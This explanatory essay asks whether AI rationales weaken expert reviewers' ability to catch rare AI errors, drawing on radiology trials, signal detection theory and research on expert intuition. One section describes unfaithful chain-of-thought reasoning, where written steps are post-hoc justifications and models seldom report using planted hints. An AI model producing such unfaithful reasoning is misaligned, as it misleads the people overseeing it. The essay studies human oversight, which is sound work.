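# Do AI rationales weaken expert reviewers' ability to notice rare failures?

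## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many organisations now let an AI system propose a conclusion and have a human specialist accept or reject it. For example, radiologists review suggested diagnoses and software developers review generated code. Often the system also supplies an AI rationale, meaning text that gives reasons for the conclusion, usually in numbered or linked steps. The standard argument for showing a rationale is that reviewers who can read the reasons can find the faulty one. However, experienced people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what, and reading a case for the AI's conclusion may keep them from sensing it. If so, reviewers who read rationales will miss more of the rare cases in which the AI is wrong.

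A chest radiology case fits the worry well. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, a team at Seoul National University Hospital gave ten readers 100 chest cases, with help from large language models (LLMs, AI systems that produce text). One patient, a 50-year-old woman, had a lump at the front of her chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a rare growth in the lining around the lung. The model's answer was synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its persuasive rationale described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. In another case, a fungal infection called mucormycosis, three of five readers were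 wrong at first, but all five were right after reading the model's correct and well-argued answer.

RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes two sessions for each reader, one without assistance and one with the model's suggestions and rationales together. This design cannot show whether the rationale led readers to miss the tumour. A reader who accepted sarcoma may have been persuaded by the rationale, may have been swayed simply because a capable model had named the disease, or may have favoured sarcoma all along.

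### What a rationale is

Rationales from current systems usually derive from a "chain of thought", the text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. This text gives the model extra working space and tends to improve its accuracy. Users often don't see this text itself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product may hide it, show a smaller model's summary of it, or display only labels such as "analysing".

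Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information passing from the prompt into the chain of thought and from there into the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer, which makes the written steps a justification after the fact. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. Another is to plant a misleading hint in the prompt and see whether the model reports using it. Reasoning models did so less than 20% of the time in 2025 work that *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful on hard problems, where the model needs it to perform well. *Lie to Me* (2026) also mentions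 some evidence that internal reasoning traces may be more faithful than the text users see.

A rationale's faithfulness to the model's reasoning only partly determines how much it helps a reviewer. An unfaithful rationale can still contain a sound argument that the reviewer can check. Lack and colleagues observe that even when a faithful rationale records exactly how the model went wrong, the reader will not necessarily reject the answer.

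### Measuring whether people notice

Tacit expertise is skill that a person uses in making judgements but cannot fully put into words. For example, a radiologist may feel that a scan looks wrong well before naming the feature responsible. Such feelings are reliable only under certain conditions, chiefly when the cues are dependable and the person has practised with feedback. An anomaly is a case that departs from the normal pattern in a way that matters, including a rare case that the AI gets wrong. Unusual cases and AI errors overlap but are not the same, since a system can recognise a rare disease and misread a common one. The claim about rationales depends on whether reviewers catch the AI's errors.

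Psychologists study this kind of noticing with signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI. The "signal" is an error by the AI. Rejecting a wrong conclusion is a hit, called a correct override in this setting. Accepting a wrong conclusion is a miss, or over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Rejecting a correct conclusion is a false alarm.

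Two quite different things determine how many hits a person scores. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell signal from noise. The response threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the person wants before speaking up. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An example from Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why percentage correct is a poor substitute. Two people take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One correctly calls 84% of the old faces "old" and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones "old", which makes 84% correct overall. The other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms, or 74% correct. The first seems to have the better memory. Yet d′ comes to about 2.0 for both, and the second person just says "old" more readily.

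Prevalence, the share of cases that contain the thing being looked for, affects where the threshold ought to be. A review of vigilance research from MITRE, an American research organisation, describes the trade-off: a cautious threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and the best setting depends on how common signals are and what each outcome is worth. In the standard formula, a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right, with

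β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases. The first ratio is then 98/2, or 49. If the second bracket equals 1, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. If catching an error matters 49 times as much as avoiding a needless objection, β falls to 1. Some reluctance to contradict a reliable system is therefore reasonable, and a drop in caught errors does not by itself prove bias. The AI's verdict on the individual case is further evidence and should move the threshold. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their threshold in the direction of an aid's verdict, but by less than the ideal amount.

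### Five routes to a missed error

A rationale could lower detection in at least five ways, and only some of them involve suppressed intuition.

The simplest mechanism is deference, in which the reviewer takes the AI to be the better judge and adopts its conclusion. A verdict alone can have this effect, but reasons may strengthen it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) draws on research in which people read explanations as "a general signal of competence" and did not weigh the content of each one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which some participants were shown an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and remarked that "the model must know something I don't". Those participants noticed the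 conflict but assumed the model was right.

Anchoring happens when the first answer a person sees pulls their own later answer toward it, even if they don't trust the AI that gave it. Someone who has just read "synovial sarcoma" starts from sarcoma and may adjust too little. In practice, anchoring is hard to separate from deference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an attempt to do so by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, who studied six breast radiologists. They shifted 30% of the AI's mammogram ratings by one category, without telling the radiologists, and showed the ratings either before or after the radiologist's own reading. They counted errors with the AI first as automation bias and harmful revisions with the AI second as anchoring. Each occurred in roughly a third of the altered cases. But giving up a correct reading after seeing the AI's rating looks more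 like deference than anchoring, and either could cause the errors made when the AI's rating came first.

A rationale also directs the reviewer's attention to the features it names. In the chest-wall case, a reader could check the nodule's outline, position and enhancement and find each as described, without looking for the feature that was evidence against sarcoma. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) warns that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. Pointing can also help, as in the Pesapane study, where heatmaps that marked the regions behind the AI's rating roughly halved both kinds of error.

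Reading a rationale might also interfere with the reviewer's perception of the case. Psychologists use the term verbal overshadowing for a decline in recognition or judgement after a person describes in words something they perceived or felt. A rationale might have a similar effect by giving the reviewer a verbal account of the case while they are still examining it. This route is the closest to the idea of displaced intuition, but it also requires the longest inference, because verbal overshadowing concerns people who produce a description themselves rather than read one.

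Finally, a rationale may make reviewers less willing to object. "This looks wrong to me" may be enough to challenge a bare verdict, but when the AI gives six tidy steps, reviewers may feel they have to name the one that fails. That is difficult when their expertise is tacit, so they may notice a problem and stay silent. An experiment on how hospitals store AI output suggests that the consequences of disagreeing matter. The ICE Community reports that radiologists were less swayed by wrong AI suggestions when they believed the system would delete its output if they disagreed, and more swayed when they believed the output would stay in the patient's record. The natural reading is that a lasting record makes disagreement more awkward, although it might also change how carefully people look.

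Whether reviewers fail to notice a problem or notice it and fail to speak affects which remedy could work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. If attention or verbal interference is the cause, the expert's sense that something is wrong is weaker or absent, and making it easier to object will not restore it. If the cause is a higher threshold for objecting, the expert still senses the problem, and an easy way to object might be enough. Deference can take either form, depending on whether the reviewer overrules a doubt or stops looking closely enough to have one.

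Sensitivity and threshold scores only partly distinguish these explanations, because a higher threshold could reflect deference, fear of leaving a record, or a sensible response to a reliable system. Researchers could also ask reviewers to privately rate their suspicion of every case, separately from the formal decision. If reviewers accepted cases they had rated as highly suspicious, that would suggest they noticed problems but stayed silent. Researchers could also vary the kind of error. If displaced recognition is the cause, a rationale should help reviewers when the mistake is a bad step in the text and hurt when the only clue is something odd in the image.

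### The comparison that isolates the reasons

Testing the claim requires reviewers to work under three conditions: unaided, with the AI's verdict only, and with both the verdict and its rationale. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the verdict, and comparing the last two shows what the rationale adds. All three conditions must use the same cases, the same AI verdicts and reviewers of similar skill. Researchers must also score the cases the AI gets wrong separately from the rest.

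Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, came close to this design. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to no AI, a "standard output", a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step rationale, and the step-by-step group had the highest overall accuracy. The standard output averaged 63 words, against 189 for the step-by-step version, and sometimes included a brief explanation, so it was not quite a bare verdict. The prompts also changed the diagnoses. The standard output was right in 75% of the 20 cases and the step-by-step output in 80%, so better advice alone could account for part of the gain. The step-by-step group still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct.

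Scoring also affects what the results mean. Spitzer and colleagues counted an override whenever a radiologist's diagnosis differed from the AI's. With free-text answers, an override counts as correct if the radiologist rejects a wrong diagnosis, even if the replacement is also wrong. Pooling all cases into one score can also hide whether people catch the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the pooled score improved with explanations even though people caught no more of those errors. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while correct overrides went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance.

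### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer judges 1,000 cases, and the AI gets 20 of them wrong. Each case has a yes-or-no answer, so anyone who rejects the AI's wrong verdict is right.

| | Unaided | Verdict only | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's errors, all 1,000 cases | 100 | 25 | 23 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Correct answers on the 20 cases the AI gets wrong | 12 | 9 | 7 |
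| Errors on the 980 cases the AI gets right | 92 | 14 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 97.7%, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would keep the rationale. But the reviewer catches 7 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 12. The verdict accounts for three of the five lost catches, and the rationale accounts for the other two, the drop from 9 to 7. A study that compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute all five to the rationale.

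The AI on its own would be right 98.0% of the time. With the rationale, the reviewer corrects 7 of the AI's errors and introduces 10 new ones, so the review slightly lowers accuracy. It is worth having only if the errors it corrects are much more serious than the ones it introduces.

The reviewer objects 17 times overall in the rationale condition, down from 23 in the verdict-only condition. Sensitivity falls only slightly, with d′ going from about 2.06 to 1.93. Most of the loss therefore comes from a higher threshold, which looks more like reluctance to object than a reduced ability to notice failures.

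With 20 errors, though, nobody could say so with confidence, or even be sure that the rationale had any effect, because a fall from 9 to 7 could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 370 AI errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 45% to 35%, if the judgements are independent. At one error in fifty, that means more than 18,000 cases per condition. Trials with experts cannot be that large, so researchers raise the error rate. Pesapane and colleagues altered 30% of the AI's ratings, and the weaker of the two models in the Seoul study was wrong in 73% of cases. Readers who see errors this frequently have good reason to stay suspicious, so their catch rate may be a poor guide to that of a reviewer whose system has been right for the past two hundred cases.

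## When theory says expert intuition deserves trust

An AI rationale that displaces a reviewer's intuition does harm only if the intuition was good. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from opposing sides of a decades-long debate among psychologists about how often expert intuition is good, but when they compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the task offers dependable cues and the expert has had a real chance to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's feeling of certainty is a poor test of whether either condition holds.

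### Two traditions

Kahneman came from the heuristics and biases tradition, which studies mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they produce. In the 1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this unfounded confidence the illusion of validity.

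*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, and that in early studies practising clinical psychologists diagnosed no better than psychology students. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg traced some of the error to inconsistency. He asked 29 clinicians to use personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighted the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Each formula contained no knowledge that its clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same profile.

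Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, is the study of experienced people doing their real jobs. It grew out of research on chess, in which Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, which weaker players often never considered. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. After a glance at the board, masters could also recall positions from real games better than novices could, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Klein found that fire commanders worked in a similar way. In his recognition-primed decision model, experts recognise a situation as typical, think of one action and test it by imagining the result.

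The two traditions also hold experts to different standards. Heuristics-and-biases researchers tend to compare an expert's judgments with the best that could be made from the available information, often by a formula, while naturalistic researchers compare the expert with colleagues. A clinician can be much better than a novice and still do worse than the formula, so the two traditions disagreed partly about what counts as good performance.

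### Cues, practice and feedback

Both men accept Simon's definition of intuition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing what anyone does when they notice that a friend looks tired. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how, so an expert's failure to explain a judgement is not evidence against it.

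If intuition is recognition, it can be only as good as the cues and the learning behind it. Kahneman and Klein's first condition is therefore a valid environment, in which observable cues are reliably linked to outcomes. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse. Public information about a company, by contrast, is little help in predicting its share price, because the price already reflects it. An environment can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where players lose many well-judged bets but good judgement still wins money over many hands.

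The second condition is enough practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet it because they estimate the chance of rain every day and find out within a day whether it rained. In one study that Larrick and Feiler cite, it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had put the chance at 90%.

Practice also teaches experts what to ignore. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman that tested something close to the worry about rationales. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether they saw it alone or before the photograph. The list was accurate and suggested no diagnosis, so neither false information nor deference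 to someone else's diagnosis can explain why the experts did worse. Larrick and Feiler attribute the result to the list disrupting the routine experts use to pick out relevant features when they look for themselves. Unlike the list, a rationale selects features to support an answer, which might reduce the disruption or make it worse.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed much of the disagreement between decision researchers and cognitive scientists to the tasks they studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly looked at experts in stable subjects, such as physics. Shanteau found evidence of skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Skill tended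 to appear where the task repeats, the material is stable, the problem can be broken into parts and feedback is available. It tended to be missing where each case is unique and experts can rely only on subjective analysis.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, of good and poor performers. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much less good at spotting signs of fraud, so it is risky to declare a whole profession trustworthy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), for example, suggests that legal reasoning and intelligence analysis arguably include tasks that meet the two conditions, although court judges and intelligence analysts are on Shanteau's list of poor performers. Both assessments could be right about different tasks.

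Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" when feedback is clear and prompt, and "wicked" when it is distorted, ambiguous or late. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A more ordinary problem is one-sided feedback. Managers learn how the people they hired turn out, but rarely learn about the people they rejected. Someone who reviews AI conclusions may be in a similar position. A colleague may point out a needless objection the same day, while an error the reviewer accepted may never be discovered. Reviewers who get this kind of feedback would learn to object less, whatever their skill.

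### Confidence and the remaining disagreements

People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it came from skill or from a crude shortcut. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Kahneman said that people who can build a simple, coherent story will feel confident however weak its basis. An AI rationale gives the reviewer such a story ready-made, in several steps that agree with one another and come from a single source. On this theory, it should make reviewers more confident in the AI's conclusion whether or not it is right.

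The theory is less clear about whether a rationale could displace recognition. Recognition is automatic and takes almost no effort, so reading a few paragraphs should not stop it. But text can change what comes to mind. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, and people asked about $30,000 think of Volkswagens. The two groups' later estimates of the average price can differ by as much as half the gap between those figures, and people confidently deny that the first figure affected them. A named diagnosis might similarly affect what a radiologist remembers. Reading also takes deliberate attention, which people need to monitor their own judgements, so a reviewer might have the right intuition and fail to follow it up.

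Kahneman and Klein continued to disagree about several practical matters. Kahneman distrusted expert intuition about unique or nearly unique problems, while Klein trusted it more. Neither would act on a gut feeling alone, and Klein told McKinsey that experts should treat it as an important data point and then evaluate it deliberately. Klein liked checklists for repetitive work in predictable settings, such as a pilot's preparations for take-off, but thought that in less clear situations people need expertise to judge whether an item applies. Kahneman thought checklists help most in unpredictable settings, because they restrain overconfidence.

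They also disagreed about when to consult intuition. Kahneman wanted to postpone it until all the information was in, because an early number becomes an anchor. Klein worried that techniques for reducing error can get in the way of insight, and if rationales displace recognition, they do what he feared. Kahneman also wanted people in meetings to write down their conclusions before any discussion, so that the first speaker would not sway the rest. The same reasoning supports human-first review, so his advice doesn't clearly favour showing rationales first.

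### Formulas and broken legs

Much of the scepticism about experts goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, of outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas or similar methods did better in 63, human judges did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference.

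Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that people are simply inept. Most tasks in these studies were noisy, and every cue was weak. Statistical methods can find weak cues and apply them consistently, which people do badly. Kahneman and Klein found no striking case in which clinicians had missed a strong cue that a formula used. They would not expect one, since people with enough experience and fast feedback usually find strong cues. Algorithms also outperform people in highly predictable tasks, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

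Meehl himself allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be in the formula, but anyone sensible would abandon its prediction. This is the best argument for keeping a human reviewer, who may know a rare and decisive fact that the system lacks.

People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, their mistaken corrections outnumber their good ones. Every case has details that the formula ignores, and most of them don't matter.

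*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is a large field study of bail judges in a big mid-Atlantic American city who received an algorithm's advice on whether to release or detain each defendant. It compared the misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests) among defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of people. By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

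The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, so neither measure would have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting monetary bail, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, as if that arrest were evidence about the defendants now before them.

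The 90% figure may not hold for other experts. Bail judges get one-sided feedback, because they never learn what a detained defendant would have done, and Shanteau found experts weak on subjects like human behaviour. A radiologist who later sees biopsy results has a better chance to learn. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. A reviewer could act on exceptions that aren't real and still miss one that is.

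Meehl's exception also covers less than it seems to, because a broken leg is a fact anyone can state and its relevance is obvious. A radiologist's unease about a scan comes with no such fact. The unease may deserve as much weight, but only if it reliably accompanies real problems, and the radiologist could have learned that connection only from experience.

### Rare failures

Reviewers get little experience of rare failures. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day for 220 days a year sees 11,000 cases a year. If a type of failure occurs once in 5,000 cases, about two of those cases will contain it, and a reviewer who misses both may learn nothing from either. The failure may have dependable signs, so the environment can be valid, but the second condition seems to fail. In *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, Hogarth and two colleagues later defined a kind environment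 as one in which the information people learn from closely matches the information they must apply their learning to. The match is poor for a reviewer trained on thousands of ordinary cases and then faced with a rare failure.

Kahneman and Klein give several examples that fit this pessimistic view. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than hail. Firefighters had no opportunity to learn how a skyscraper fire behaves when the structure's heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. They say that picking out the few loans that will default is a low-validity task because defaults are rare, and that algorithms now do most of it. None of these examples isolates the effect of rarity. Hail may be harder to predict for physical reasons, and borrowers default because of events that no loan officer could foresee. Rarity need not weaken a cue, since a very rare disease can have an unmistakable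 sign, but it does reduce the chance to learn that sign from one's own cases.

Experts may not need to learn what each rare failure looks like, though. The reviewer in the example sees only two failures a year but nearly 11,000 ordinary cases, which is ample practice at learning what normal looks like. A failure could then stand out because it doesn't fit, even if the reviewer has never seen that kind before. Klein regards the ability to recognise anomalies as a mark of expertise, and Kahneman agreed that experts who do so are detecting a broken pattern in the outside world. Some physicians can tell that a case belongs to no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The chess results are consistent with this, since masters had learned the structure of real games.

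If people learn to notice failures by seeing them, veterans should do no better than juniors on kinds of failure neither group has seen, and training should help only with the kinds it covers. If people instead learn what is normal, veterans should do better even on new kinds of failure. They should lose much of that advantage when ordinary cases change, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner, and they should raise more false alarms about cases that are odd but harmless. An experiment could distinguish between these two views by giving veterans and juniors a mix of unfamiliar failures and equally unusual cases with nothing wrong.

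Experts can also learn about rare failures second-hand, which the pessimistic view doesn't account for. People learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them. Larrick and Feiler point out that doctors can study rare cases in detail and that pilots can rehearse emergencies in simulators. This doesn't help with the first case of its kind, because someone must already have discovered the failure before others can learn about it.

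The view that experts learn normality has more serious gaps. It offers no useful predictions about failures that look normal, and the wrong diagnosis in the Seoul chest case may have been such a failure. Strong pattern recognition may also make experts miss an anomaly. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that experts quickly match an unfamiliar case to a familiar pattern and then feel too sure of the match to check it, whereas a novice with a weaker first impression would stop and think.

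Some evidence also suggests that learning a standard can make certain judgments worse. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* found that expertise made people more accurate at judging high-level competitions but less accurate at judging low-level ones. The proposed explanation is that experts become tuned to near-ideal performance and discriminate less well the further a performance is from it. If so, an expert could still notice that something is far from normal but might be worse at telling a serious departure from a trivial one.

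That distinction matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer feels that something is odd in 90% of true failures and only 5% of ordinary cases, which would be impressive. Over a year, that feeling would catch about two failures and raise about 550 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 280 would be real. A reviewer who rejected the AI's conclusion each time would do a lot of damage, and one who got feedback on every alarm might reasonably learn to ignore the feeling. It would still be a good reason to take a second look, if second looks take little effort. This is close to Klein's advice to treat a gut feeling as a data point and then evaluate it.

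A rationale could interfere at that stage. Klein told McKinsey that people easily lose track of how much they have explained away while holding on to a first impression, and he suggested showing them a list of it. An AI rationale may explain away an odd feature before the reviewer has had time to find it odd.

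## Field studies of how experts notice trouble

Much of the case for expert intuition comes from interviews with firefighters, nurses and other people who do urgent work. The interviews show in detail how experts come to feel that something is wrong, but they can't show how often the feeling is right, because nobody counted the times when it was wrong. A few studies of doctors have counted those times, with mixed results.

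### How fire commanders decide

In research for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back through it, asking at each decision point what the officer had seen, known and wanted, and what else he could have done. They avoided simply asking why he had acted, since people tend to speculate about their own motives.

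Most officers said they hadn't compared any options. The researchers had guessed that officers short of time would compare only two, and they thought this a radical idea. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and did what that type called for. Officers weighed options against each other at 18 points (just under 12%) and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. They made about 78% of the decisions in less than a minute.

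The 81% figure would have been lower under a narrower definition of a decision. Klein and colleagues counted any moment at which another action was possible, whether or not the officer had thought of it. When an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes suggested options themselves. But they looked for deliberate comparison first and turned to other explanations only when they failed to find it, so the officers were probably not just repeating what the researchers hoped to hear.

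The recognition-primed decision model came out of these interviews. One commander's response to an apartment fire illustrates it. He went to a building with a suspected basement fire and saw no smoke at the front. In the basement he found flames climbing a laundry chute. From these cues he recognised the type of fire, one spreading up a vertical shaft and still small enough to put out. Recognising the type gave him a goal (put it out), a typical action (attack it from above) and an expectation (a hose on the second floor would get there in time).

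The expectation was wrong. The fire had already passed the third floor, and smoke was coming from the eaves at the front. The commander worked out that the flames must have hit the ceiling of the fourth floor and spread along the hall. His goal changed from putting out the fire to getting people out, and he called for more crews. He also wanted the front staircase kept clear, although he had paid it little attention before. In this model, a failed expectation makes the expert reassess the situation, and the new assessment changes which facts seem important.

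Some expectations include a time limit. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source. When it didn't, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

The model's last step, imagining the result of an action, is called mental simulation. Another commander had to rescue a woman who was hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He considered two standard devices in turn and rejected each because fitting it could injure her. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to secure themselves to a ladder. The whole process took less than a minute. Mental simulation had helped him reject the first two options, but he didn't foresee that a belt made to fit over a thick protective coat would be too loose on a slender woman. She slipped through it and fell into the arms of the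 crew below. He realised only afterwards that a simple rope would have worked better.

An AI rationale could affect this process at the start by naming the type of case before the reviewer has recognised one. The reviewer might then form expectations that fit the AI's answer and see no reason to check facts that conflict with a different answer. This is an inference from the model, which describes people who assess a situation for themselves.

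### The floor that collapsed

Recognising a familiar situation is different from noticing that something doesn't fit. A mismatch prompted the officer to think again at only three of the 156 decision points, one of which became a famous example of expert intuition.

A captain was leading firefighters on the first floor of a house. They sprayed water on flames in the next room, but the flames kept coming back. The room was unusually hot and unusually quiet. The captain didn't know what was going on, but he ordered his men out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, which explained why the water had so little effect and why it was both hot and quiet.

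A fire captain got his crew out of a burning building without suspecting that there was a fire in the basement, and he attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed that the usual relationship between heat, sound and water did not hold. If they were right, the case supports the idea that experts learn what is normal and can detect a failure they have never seen.

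However, the captain was describing an event from ten years earlier, and he had since learned the explanation. The 1988 report also contains two versions of the story. In the main text, the floor collapses within a minute of the crew leaving. In the longer account in an appendix, the captain stays behind because his men think a colleague is missing, and he jumps out of a window as the floor of the next room gives way. A later retelling in Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* calls him a lieutenant and says the fire failed to match his "mental model", a phrase typical of the researchers. That passage omits the captain's own explanation, which was a sixth sense.

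In the middle of winter, a storage tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The local chiefs had never dealt with anything like it. They could see that the situation was abnormal, but their experience with ordinary fires gave them no typical action to fall back on. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. They struggled for two days, took a third just to plan, and contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires. Not knowing what to do matters less for a reviewer who only has to flag a suspicious case and pass it on than for one who has to supply the right answer.

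### Nurses and sick babies

In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, the nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein write that the nurses at first couldn't describe how they did it, but identified cues when the researchers asked about specific incidents. Some of these cues were missing from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

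*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes one incident in detail. An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee near the end of a shift when she walked past a baby who caught her eye. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She checked the chart and found that his temperature was unstable. A small puncture from a blood test was still bleeding after several minutes. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

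The trainee had noticed several of these signs. She had recorded the baby's temperature falling over four readings and turned up the incubator's heat because she thought he was cold. Her supervisor recognized the falling temperature as part of a pattern that meant he was ill. So a person can record the relevant facts without seeing what they mean together. A rationale explaining the connection would have helped this trainee, but one attributing the falling temperature to a cool incubator would have confirmed her mistake.

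Stories like this don't show how much better the experienced nurses were. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 less experienced ones at three hospitals. That allows some comparison, but the experienced group qualified partly because their managers nominated them as experts, which is a weaker standard than a record of how many sick babies each nurse caught or missed.

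### Doubting the first interpretation

In their 2004 paper, Klein and colleagues used such incidents to challenge an older account of how people detect problems, in which small discrepancies pile up until they pass a threshold and the person becomes concerned. They reviewed a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from earlier projects and added eight new interviews, five about wildfires and three with surgeons. They concluded that the hard part is often seeing a discrepancy at all. People interpret events through a "frame", a story that explains the facts so far, which influences what they notice next. The nurse who saw mottled skin, for example, was already watching for babies who were getting worse.

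An expert may also notice that something is missing. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US naval commander received a report that Iraq had fired an Exocet missile in his direction. He prepared his crew but noticed that no other ship was sending messages about it. If the missile were real, every ship in the area should have been warning the others. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and it was. A reviewer who checks only the features a rationale lists could easily overlook such an absence.

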